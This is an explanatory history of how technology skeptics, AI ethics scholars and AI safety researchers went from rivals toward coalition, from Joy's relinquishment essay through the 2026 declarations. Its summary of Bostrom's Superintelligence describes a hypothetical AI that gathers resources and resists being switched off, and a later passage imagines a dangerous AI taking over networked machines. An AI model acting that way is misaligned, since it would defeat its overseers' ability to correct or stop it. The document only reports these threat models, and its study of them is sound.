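# How technology skeptics and AI risk advocates moved from opponents toward coalition

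## Who are the three groups, and where did each come from?

People who want limits on artificial intelligence (AI) have reached that view from different starting points. Relinquishment critics were writers and campaign groups of the 2000s who wanted to stop some research in genetics, nanotechnology or robotics. AI ethics scholars study and oppose harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, surveillance and labor exploitation. AI safety researchers work on keeping advanced AI under control and worry most about catastrophe and extinction. These groups ignored or attacked one another for most of the time since 2000, but in 2025 and 2026 campaigners from opposing groups signed the same declarations.

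The term "technology skeptics" covers the relinquishment critics, the AI ethics scholars, and the labor, faith and digital rights groups that distrust the AI industry. A coalition is a set of groups that campaign together for stated demands, whether or not they share the same reasons. For example, a union that fears for jobs and a researcher who fears extinction can back the same demand even if each thinks the other is wrong about why it matters.

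### Relinquishment critics

Relinquishment means giving up the development of a technology because people judge it too dangerous. The word entered this debate through Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) called for "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines might copy themselves, so one person with the right knowledge could start a disaster that nobody could stop. He blamed commercial pressure. Governments had built the worst weapons of the twentieth century, but companies were developing these technologies for sale, and Joy saw "no profit in publicizing the dangers". He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, and an oath for scientists. Markoff (2000), who covered the essay as news, called Joy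 "an unlikely prophet", a fair description because Joy continued to write software for a living. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, soon replied in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that the technologies were inevitable and needed oversight.

Bill McKibben, an environmental writer with a post at Middlebury College in Vermont, feared a loss of meaning more than a disaster. In Salon's *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003), an interview about his 2003 book *Enough*, McKibben argued that children whose parents had chosen their temperament or intelligence would never know which traits were their own. He opposed germline engineering, meaning genetic changes that pass to descendants, but accepted gene therapy for people who are already ill. Reason's *Enough Already*, a hostile review, portrayed him as trying to stop biotechnology, nanotechnology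 and robotics outright, a much broader position than he took in the interview. McKibben described germline engineering as a service for the whims of the very rich. When the interviewer pointed out that opponents of abortion were also fighting human cloning, McKibben answered that he was not looking for an alliance with social conservatives. He wanted progressives to take up the issue, and he counted Greenpeace among his allies.

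The ETC Group gave this side a standing organization. It began with campaigns about seeds, which ETC Group's *About ETC* dates to 1977, and for years it was called the Rural Advancement Foundation International. ETC Group (2001) announced the new name and a wider agenda. Its staff, working from an office in Winnipeg, Canada, then turned to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

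ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) warned that companies were already selling products containing nanoparticles nobody had properly tested, and that a few corporations might eventually monopolize the means of manufacturing matter itself. In a press release, the group's director, Pat Mooney, complained of "an almost-total political and regulatory vacuum". The group asked governments for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It also wanted no work on molecular manufacturing, even in the laboratory, until society at large had understood and assessed it, and it proposed an international convention to evaluate new technologies in general. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the research.

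*The Big Down* argued that the first questions about any new technology should be who owns it and who controls it. AI ethics scholars later asked much the same questions of AI companies. The group also hoped that nanotechnology would give scattered movements something in common, and it listed campaigners on workers' rights, disability rights, food security, toxic chemicals and weapons. This plan for a coalition did not include AI safety advocates.

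### AI safety and its transhumanist origins

AI safety began among people who looked forward to the technologies that Joy and McKibben feared. Most of them were transhumanists. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998) summarized their view as "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". His *What is Transhumanism?* (1998) rejected the assumption that human nature stays constant while everything around it changes, a position almost exactly opposite to McKibben's "good enough".

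The Extropians were the liveliest transhumanist circle of the 1990s. The Observer (1995) described them, gathered in a crowded apartment in Culver City, California, as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as a measure of intelligence, energy, vitality and growth, among other qualities that Extropians wanted to increase. Max More, a British philosopher, had co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the institute's email list to 1991. The list was important because several people who later built AI safety wrote to it.

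One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a mostly self-educated young writer on AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that he posted his work to the Extropians and founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* names the Atkinses, who were internet entrepreneurs, as the first funders. Other early money came from transhumanists and futurists, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted encyclopedia entry.

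The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first aimed to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. MIRI's own history gives the founding goal as accelerating progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then came to think that such a machine would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to make it share them. MIRI dates the resulting change of direction to between 2000 and 2003, while Wikipedia dates it to 2005. The change may have been more gradual than either date suggests. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an early notice by Yudkowsky, listed both "seed AI", meaning AI that can understand and rewrite itself, and "Friendly AI", meaning goal designs that would keep it benevolent, as research topics.

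The founders of AI safety wanted to build superintelligence well, not to prevent it. Bostrom supplied the concept that made sense of this position. *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* defines existential risks as "ways in which humankind could go extinct or have its potential permanently destroyed". If humanity's potential includes outgrowing its biology, then surviving forever unchanged would also be an enormous loss. Joy could have accepted the part about extinction, but neither he nor McKibben saw much value in the part about potential. *Existential Risks*, which Bostrom wrote at Yale, names nanotechnology and machine intelligence, two of the technologies on Joy's own list, and describes unprecedented opportunities in them as well as risks.

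Early AI safety advocates blamed hardly anyone for the danger they saw. They thought it came from a hard technical problem, and they asked for researchers and donations to work on it. Bostrom moved to Oxford and founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. The field later drew people and money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and more money from technology fortunes. In 2014 the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and several others founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks. Elon Musk gave it $10 million the next year. Skeptics noticed that people who had grown rich from technology were paying for much of the work on its dangers.

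### AI ethics

AI ethics formed as a field mainly in the 2010s and owed almost nothing to the Extropians. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces it to machine ethics, critical theory, research on algorithmic bias and fairness, and science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. AI ethics scholars worried about harms that were already happening. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* gives typical examples: policing that falls hardest on people of color, hiring systems that rate women's résumés lower, and traumatic, low-paid work done by contractors in Kenya for OpenAI.

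The scholars blamed the companies that build such systems, and also the underlying prejudices and inequalities that the systems reproduce. They asked regulators to address present harms and hold developers responsible for them. In their view, developers have real choices about what they build, and so can't easily excuse themselves by saying that somebody else would have built it anyway.

Several of the best-known figures worked inside the industry they criticized. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she lost the job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of ever-larger language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the paper. Meredith Whittaker also worked at Google, where she helped organize the 2018 staff walkout over sexual harassment. She co-founded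 the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI, and later became president of the messaging service Signal.

This position was financially insecure because a company that pays for criticism of its own products can stop paying, as everyone in the field knew after 2020. Gebru set up the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. Ford had also backed the older skeptics. ETC Group thanked the foundation for support in its 2006–07 annual report. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the skeptics' money came largely from established charitable foundations, while AI safety relied on individual donors from the technology business.

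### Overlaps and disputed labels

The groups had ties from the start. The Foresight Institute, a small nonprofit that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler started in California in the 1980s, had dealings with nearly all the early figures. Joy spoke at its first nanotechnology conference in 1989. Yudkowsky rushed out a paper called "Coding a Transhuman AI" in time for a Foresight gathering in May 2000, and Bostrom tried out his account of existential risks at one of its meetings. The ETC Group listed Foresight among the watchdogs of nanotechnology, while noting that it was "decidedly pro-nano". These people had read many of the same books and believed many of the same forecasts, but they disagreed about what to do.

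McKibben sided with the AI risk advocates early. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, McKibben recalled the warnings in *Enough* and supported slowing the work down "by whatever peaceful means we can". He knew that Musk was among the letter's backers, and joked about stopped clocks. Many AI ethics scholars attacked the letter. MIRI has changed its position the most. It set out to accelerate superintelligence, and now wants to stop AI development until researchers can align AI with human values. This amounts to relinquishment, though MIRI presents the halt as temporary.

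Some people reject the labels others give them. Joy insisted that he was not a Luddite and pointed to his career building computers. Bristow and colleagues object to using "ethics" and "safety" as names for rival camps. They argue that concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, and that a biased police algorithm is a safety problem for anyone it picks out. They also stress that the camps overlap and disagree internally. Schneier on Security divides the field into "doomsayers" and "reformers", who correspond roughly to AI safety and AI ethics, and "warriors", who talk about AI in terms of national security and competition with China. The labels are useful for following who argued with whom, but they are a poor guide to what any one person believes.

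### Timeline

- **April 2000:** Joy calls for relinquishment in *Wired* magazine.
- **July 2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute.
- **2002:** Bostrom publishes his paper on existential risks.
- **2003:** The ETC Group demands a moratorium on new nanomaterials, and McKibben publishes *Enough*.
- **December 2020:** Gebru leaves Google in a dispute over a paper on language models.
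- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause.
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute publishes a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- **March 2026:** Campaigners from several camps issue the Pro-Human AI Declaration.
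- **May 2026:** Pope Leo XIV calls for regulation of the technology industry in an encyclical on AI, as The Nation (2026) reported.

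## Why did early AI safety thinkers reject giving up dangerous technology?

Most early AI safety thinkers believed Joy's forecast but rejected his proposal to give up dangerous technology. They thought nobody could enforce a worldwide halt on a profitable technology, and that a failed attempt would leave the work to the least careful people. Some of them also thought a successful halt would itself be a disaster, because humanity would never outgrow its biology. Political evidence could change people's minds about whether a halt is enforceable, but the second objection depends on what they want humanity to become.

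### Joy's argument

Joy took the technical forecast from Kurzweil. They met at a conference in the autumn of 1998, where Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book in which people gain near immortality by merging with robots. Joy had designed computers for most of his life but had never felt that he was building something intelligent, and he doubted that nanotechnology would work any time soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy now expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough for everything Kurzweil described.

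Joy's argument starts from self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a machine or organism that copies itself can turn one mistake into millions. Joy had seen runaway copying in his 25 years of work on computer networks, where at worst it takes down a service. In the physical world, it could kill people on a huge scale or destroy the biosphere.

Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs usually needed large facilities. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require none of these, so a small group could cause a catastrophe with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". If he was right, guarding materials would no longer help much, and governments would have to consider limiting the knowledge.

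Joy then turned to the scientists who built the atomic bomb. They began because they feared that Hitler would get one first. They continued after Germany surrendered, mainly, Joy thought, because the project had momentum and the first test was close. After the war the United States proposed handing nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The plan failed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the arms race followed. Joy concluded that scientists have to decide whether to stop a project before it gains momentum. He thought this would be harder for the new technologies because so many companies expected to profit from them.

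Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that the shield might attack the biosphere, much as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. Some futurists wanted to leave Earth, but that would abandon most people, and the same dangers might follow the colonists. That left relinquishment, which Joy thought had worked before. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, and treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

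The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly expanded its weapons program, as Russia's president admitted in 1992. Governments could also give up biological weapons and keep vaccines, but the civilian and dangerous uses of the technologies on Joy's list are hard to tell apart. Joy saw this problem and expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, inside companies as well as government laboratories. He also expected people to resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets. But he never listed the research that should stop, an omission his critics stressed.

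### Kurzweil, More and Dertouzos reply

Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and had helped to cause them. In public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He attributed their disagreement to the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how much technology to give up at once. Joy wanted to give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology, while Kurzweil favored giving up particular designs. He supported a Foresight Institute guideline against building anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. He also liked a design called the broadcast architecture, in which replicating machines carry no copy of their own instructions and have to fetch them from a secure central server, so they stop multiplying if the server stops sending instructions.

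Kurzweil thought broader bans were hopeless for two reasons. He saw nanotechnology as the end point of a trend toward smaller parts in every industry, so there was no single project to stop. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where only terrorists would have the expertise. The first argument is good, but it applies best to work that is cheap and easy to hide, and less well to work that needs huge, visible facilities. The second seems overstated. People working in secret would lose access to the open literature, suppliers and most of their trained colleagues, so a ban might slow them down considerably even if it never stopped them.

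Kurzweil relied on defenses to handle whatever got through. He pointed to computer viruses, which had once looked capable of destroying networks. Defenses had kept their damage below a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers. He acknowledged that computer viruses don't kill people, but argued that this makes people more willing to release them and that society would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. However, antivirus engineers learn from each attack, which would be impossible after an attack that killed everyone. Kurzweil also conceded that the broadcast architecture can't work in ordinary biology, where every cell carries its own instructions. His defenses included computer-assisted surveillance, which threatens privacy much as Joy's inspections do.

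Max More was angrier, calling relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling" in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people, many of them sick or poor, would never agree to give up technologies that could help them. The world had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect than these technologies. If only responsible countries held back, they would be disarming themselves, so More wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on defenses at the same time. He thought people should deal with advanced AI by gradually merging with it.

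This advice could start a race, because a country that speeds up gives its rivals a reason to speed up too. Joy had named such a race as perhaps the greatest danger. More gave no reason to expect that a lead would last, or that whoever held it would use it for defense.

More's ethical case rests partly on the harm done by delay. People die every day of disease and old age, which he called the "serial extinction" of humanity, and he argued that anyone who holds back a cure shares the blame. This is a serious objection to banning genetic medicine but a weaker one to a narrow ban, and More himself accepted voluntary limits where a safer route existed. He also went further than Kurzweil, writing that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival. He found mere survival inadequate and valued knowledge and the drive to go beyond human limits, so evidence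 about enforcement could not have resolved his disagreement with Joy on this point.

Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was not a transhumanist. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he argued that nobody can foresee what a technology will do. Engineers built shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the Pentagon's research agency built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying more machines. Both became important because they let people share information, which their builders hadn't planned. Dertouzos noted that people still couldn't agree whether cars had been good for society, and asked how Joy could know in advance which technologies to give up. He also doubted that faster chips would make machines smarter. He would wait for evidence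 and stay "ready to stop, when danger is imminent".

Kurzweil and Dertouzos both rejected giving up dangerous technology, but Kurzweil did so because he thought he could see where technology was heading, while Dertouzos thought nobody could. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a magazine exchange, Kurzweil called Dertouzos's skepticism shortsighted and described holding a conversation with a German speaker through translation software. Dertouzos answered that such systems worked only in restricted settings, and that nobody had grounds to say whether machine intelligence would arrive.

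If consequences are as unpredictable as Dertouzos said, then the promised benefits are as doubtful as the dangers, and his argument supports neither side. Waiting until danger is imminent also works only if a warning comes in time. Joy had already pointed out that a breakthrough might come as suddenly as the first cloned mammal. In 2000, Dertouzos saw no prospect of research leading to intelligent machines, and progress in AI since then has counted against that view. Still, he was more open to stopping a whole field than Kurzweil or More was.

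### Yudkowsky's case against slowing down

Kurzweil and More wrote mostly about nanotechnology and disease. Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a document for the Singularity Institute. He thought relinquishment might make some sense for cloning or genetically modified food, where opponents only have to keep a technology rare. But a single success with AI or nanotechnology anywhere could change everything, so a ban would have to stop every group on Earth forever.

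He objected above all to Joy's use of the word "we". He argued that if humanity were united enough to give up AI, it could more easily end world hunger. At best, he thought, the United States and most other nations might ban AI, but computers would keep getting cheaper. A nation outside the agreement could then build AI, later a small faction could, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". He wanted to see a worldwide retreat from nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe in one from computing.

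Yudkowsky also opposed slowing down. He expected that as computers improved, building an AI would take less intelligence, but working out how to make one friendly would take as much as before. With enough computing power, people who understood nothing about safety would be able to build AI, so he wanted a friendly one built soon after AI became feasible. A delay would still have given researchers more time to solve the safety problem, but Yudkowsky could discount that benefit because he thought the safety work would be small. He predicted that a project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. The institute later lost confidence that the work would be so small, and its call for a halt depends on that change.

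He also put the case as arithmetic. A member of a mailing list had sided with Joy about the danger, made fun of the word relinquishment, and asked AI developers to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, replied that people who can't tolerate any existential risk will choose badly. He compared two options:

- a certain 20 percent risk of disaster;
- a 1 percent chance of no risk at all, with a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk.

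The gamble carries a 59.4 percent risk (0.99 × 60), nearly three times the certain risk. Yudkowsky thought Joy was taking this gamble, since a failed ban would push AI or nanotechnology into the hands of secretive factions.

The arithmetic is right, but Yudkowsky made up the inputs as an illustration. If a failed ban raises the risk from 20 to 60 percent, as he assumed, trying for a ban is the better choice once its chance of success passes two thirds. If a failed ban raised the risk only to 25 percent, a one-in-five chance of success would be enough to break even. The choice therefore depends on how likely a ban is to work and how much harm a failed one does, and in 2001 nobody had good evidence on either. The list member had also asked for a delay, which is easier to get than a permanent ban. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who wanted to slow down should first explain in detail why it would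 reduce the risk.

He also distrusted ordinary regulation. He expected Congress to write rules about unbreakable commands, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, and he doubted that any court could check whether an AI was truly friendly. He preferred to trust the leading researchers, who he thought would be the brightest and therefore the most likely to take safety seriously. Competition among companies has since made that trust look naive.

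Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin scientist who also worried about AI, thought the Singularity Institute (SIAI) had made a basic mistake in ignoring politics. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that safe AI would need the political process. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds, and said nobody had ever managed to. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard admitted that he didn't have all the answers about how to regulate, but he wanted regulation because he thought unsafe AI was very likely without it. Yudkowsky had a fair point about the missing details, but hardly anyone in the field was trying to supply them.

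### Bostrom's definition and his alternative

Bostrom made the most careful case against relinquishment in his 2002 paper. He and Joy roughly agreed on how great the danger was. Joy had quoted the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that humanity faced at least a 30 percent risk of extinction, and Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. Bostrom also thanked Joy, among others, for discussions that had improved the paper.

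They differed over what counts as a disaster. Bostrom counted a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction, and he sorted existential disasters into four kinds:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out suddenly.
- **Crunches:** human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, meaning life beyond present human limits.
- **Shrieks:** people reach posthumanity, but only a narrow and mostly undesirable form of it.
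- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilization slowly loses the things that made it valuable.

Bostrom counted a permanent halt to technology as a crunch, whatever the reason for it. By his definitions, failing to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster, which he called "technological arrest", so there would be no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology. He used that label a little loosely, since his list of crunches reserves it for cases where the technical obstacles prove too great. The list puts deliberate halts under misguided world government and other static societies. His example was a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that came to dominate the world.

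Bostrom's definition of existential risk settles part of the argument before anyone has compared the risks. Suppose Joy could have shown that giving up nanotechnology and AI forever would guarantee human survival. By Bostrom's definition, this would still have replaced a possible disaster with a certain one, at least if posthumanity depends on those technologies. McKibben would have said that nothing was lost. The two could agree on every probability in the paper and still disagree about whether giving up the technologies would be a disaster. Bostrom was open about the view of what humanity should become that was built into his definition, but later readers who picked up the phrase "existential risk" could easily miss it.

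The definition doesn't rule out everything Joy wanted, though. A society can give up one weapon, or wait thirty years, without losing its long-term potential. Bostrom also thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and he didn't want them to dominate planning. But he noted that if a good future has to include the people alive today, a delay of eighty years would itself be a major existential risk, unless somebody found a way to extend or preserve their lives. He left open whether a good future has to include them.

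Bostrom also had a practical objection, unrelated to posthumanity. If a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, he wrote, "it is probably impossible to prevent it from being developed". The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies can be built without rare materials or large factories. A leaky ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violators do limited harm, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could end everything. This is a strong argument against relying on a ban alone, but Bostrom gave little evidence that trying to restrict a technology would make matters worse, which was the claim More and Yudkowsky cared about most.

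He proposed differential technological development instead of bans. Governments and funders should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. For example, they would support vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons, and deploy defenses against nanotechnology before many countries could use it to attack. He assumed that all of these technologies would arrive, and wanted to change the order. Unlike Kurzweil, he did not assume that defense would keep pace by itself.

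Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early. He argued that its dangers were ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what", and that a safe superintelligence could advise people on policy and help them build defenses against nanotechnology faster. Getting nanotechnology first, in his view, would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had made the same comparison a year earlier. Bostrom's preference was consistent with how he ranked the threats. Among possible causes of sudden extinction, he listed the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation that we might be living in.

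A simple model shows what the argument needs. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence causes a disaster, and *r* the chance in each decade that something else does so first. Assume that a safe superintelligence would end the other risks. If it arrives after *t* decades, the chance of coming through is

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*)^*t*

If the risk from superintelligence never changes, every decade of waiting only adds other risks, and Bostrom is right to want superintelligence soon. But safety research during the wait might make superintelligence less risky. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and each decade of waiting carries a 2 percent risk from other causes. Then a thirty-year delay is worth it if it brings the risk from superintelligence below about 26 percent. By this reasoning, someone who thinks nanotechnology is the main danger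 and that more time won't make AI much safer should hurry, while someone who thinks AI is the main danger and that safety research needs decades should wait. Safety advocates who later called for a halt could therefore keep most of Bostrom's framework and change the estimates.

Bostrom was also more willing than Joy to use force. Joy wanted treaties, inspections and scientists brave enough to blow the whistle. Bostrom imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a general assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. In his scenario, dangerous replicators would soon be easy to build and hard to defend against, so countries would have to limit the uses of assemblers "temporarily but effectively" and monitor one another. They would pressure any nation that refused to join and, if that failed, threaten or attack it. Bostrom regarded the decision to develop such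 a technology without adequate regulation as an act of aggression, though he thought the attackers might owe the country's people compensation.

Bostrom accepted that governments may forcibly restrain a technology for a while, which fits poorly with his doubts about bans. If powerful states could hold back assemblers long enough to build defenses, perhaps they could hold back AI long enough to make it safe. He didn't propose that, because he expected superintelligence to reduce the other risks, but it would be wrong to count him among people who oppose all limits.

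### How the field judged relinquishment a decade later

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013), a technical report for MIRI, surveyed proposals for dealing with the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. The journal version (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) has a short section on the proposal to "relinquish technology". Most writers rejected broad relinquishment, and Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider it viable. They knew of no case in which people had given up a general, multi-use technology "for good", and saw no theoretical reason to expect one.

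McKibben had offered historical cases of societies giving up technology. China gave up ocean voyages in the 1400s, and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. More recently, Western countries had abandoned the pesticide DDT, ozone-destroying CFCs, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. They added that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably doesn't, and that American farmers widely grow modified crops. These replies do show that relinquishment tends not to last, but a temporary halt can be useful without being permanent. Japan went without firearms for a very long time on McKibben's account, and a safety researcher who wanted time to solve a technical problem would have welcomed even a fraction of that.

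The survey also records a better objection from the sociologist James Hughes. Countries that gave up biological weapons could keep peaceful biotechnology, he argued, but with AGI there would be no clear line between safe and dangerous research. The writer Gwern Branwen, however, had noticed that progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive chip factories, which governments could regulate and nobody could build in secret. This weakens the idea of a lone hacker whom no law could reach.

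Sotala and Yampolskiy viewed regulation more favorably. They saw great difficulties in it, but they considered an arms race to build AGI one of the worst possible outcomes and listed regulation among the most promising medium-term approaches. They also doubted that anyone could apply differential development with confidence. Better communication networks, for example, might give a dangerous AI more machines to take over, or might be harder to attack. Sotala worked at MIRI, and their survey mostly covers writers who already took AGI risk seriously, so it is good evidence of what the field believed but weaker evidence that the field was right.

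### What the campaigns won in law

Meanwhile, people outside AI safety were trying to get laws passed. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could break apart. Two years later he called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Joy also worried that humanity could be divided into "several separate and unequal species". Fukuyama sat on President George W. Bush's bioethics council and wanted a new federal agency to regulate human biotechnology, but Congress never created one.

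McKibben's *Enough* didn't lead to a federal law against germline engineering either. In December 2015, Congress used a spending bill to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with deliberately altered human embryos, but the book probably had little influence on that decision. It had come out twelve years earlier, and new gene-editing tools had since made germline engineering a much more immediate prospect.

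Human cloning produced the broadest alliance of the period. Jeremy Rifkin, a veteran campaigner against the biotechnology industry, formed the alliance with social conservatives that McKibben hadn't wanted. In 2002 he and the conservative editor William Kristol called for a ban. Conservatives objected to the destruction of embryos, while Rifkin and others on the left objected to companies turning human life into a product. The House of Representatives voted to ban all human cloning in 2001, by 265 to 162, and again in 2003, by 241 to 155. The Senate passed neither bill. Nearly every senator opposed cloning to produce children, but many wanted to let scientists clone embryos for medical research, and this disagreement blocked every version of the ban. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005.

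The alliance could win a vote in one chamber even though its members disagreed about almost everything else. It lost when it insisted on a total ban and rejected a narrower one that most of its opponents would have accepted. Left and right allied again over AI in 2026.

The ETC Group fared worse with nanotechnology. It called for a moratorium in January 2003, but the U.S. Congress passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) without one, and President Bush signed it that December. Congress wanted the United States to lead in nanotechnology and commercialize it faster. The act authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, with less than 1 percent for the Environmental Protection Agency.

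The U.S. Congress gave the critics' concerns some attention. It ordered public discussions, such as citizens' panels, and research on the ethical, legal and environmental effects of nanotechnology. It also told the federal nanotechnology program to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". A federal statute now mentioned superhuman AI, but only as a possible side effect of another technology. The Singularity Institute wasn't asking for a law on AI, and Joy had no organization to push for one.

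The act also required a one-time study of responsible development, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies. That list looks more like the agenda of Kurzweil and the Foresight Institute than that of the ETC Group. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil told a congressional hearing that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. His testimony doesn't prove that he shaped the bill, but Congress chose to fund the technology and study its dangers, as he had recommended, rather than impose the pause that the ETC Group wanted.

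The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* confirms that the council set up the review committee Congress had ordered. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the agencies' authorizations ended with fiscal year 2008, but many of the act's other provisions have no expiry date.

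## How did AI ethics and AI safety become rivals?

AI ethics and AI safety developed separately, with different conferences and different kinds of evidence. Until about 2020, most people in either field could work without responding to the other. A few researchers saw a rift forming and tried to close it. The rift became a public quarrel in 2023, when AI safety advocates twice made headlines around the world and AI ethics scholars felt they had to reply. But more people signed statements from both sides that year than the quarrel would suggest.

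### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In 2002, Bostrom had ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among possible causes of sudden extinction. In 2014 he published a book on the subject, *Superintelligence*. He argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. Gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would usually help it achieve that goal, so it could be deadly without malice. The book reached far more people than the Extropians' mailing list had. Elon Musk recommended it that August, and in October he compared building AI to "summoning the demon".

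In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and thousands of others signed. They asked for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but not for a halt. The attached research agenda covered unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability for self-driving cars, as well as the control of machines smarter than people. AI safety's first big public appeal therefore included nearer-term problems, though few of them made the headlines.

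Even this mild request drew ridicule. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, gives a Luddite Award for the year's worst opposition to innovation. ITIF (2016) announced that "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse had won with 27 percent of a public vote. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was a Luddite and that hardly anyone invested more in AI than Musk, but complained that doomsday talk would frighten policymakers and the public into supporting less research. Gizmodo objected that the letter's signers wanted responsible oversight so that society could benefit from AI.

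The other nominees included states that had limited automatic license plate readers, a group fighting genetically modified food, and campaigners for a ban on "killer robots". Most of the people on the list had little to do with one another, though ITIF saw them as one movement against innovation. Weapons were an exception, and ITIF (2015) named Hawking in that nomination too because he had signed a second Future of Life Institute letter, from July 2015, calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select targets without meaningful human control. Musk and the linguist Noam Chomsky, unlikely allies, had also signed it.

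Human rights groups had been campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. They feared that machines would kill civilians and that nobody could be held responsible, while AI safety researchers worried more about an arms race in military AI. Both groups could support a ban without agreeing on the reasons for it or on whether superintelligence was possible.

### AI ethics builds its own field

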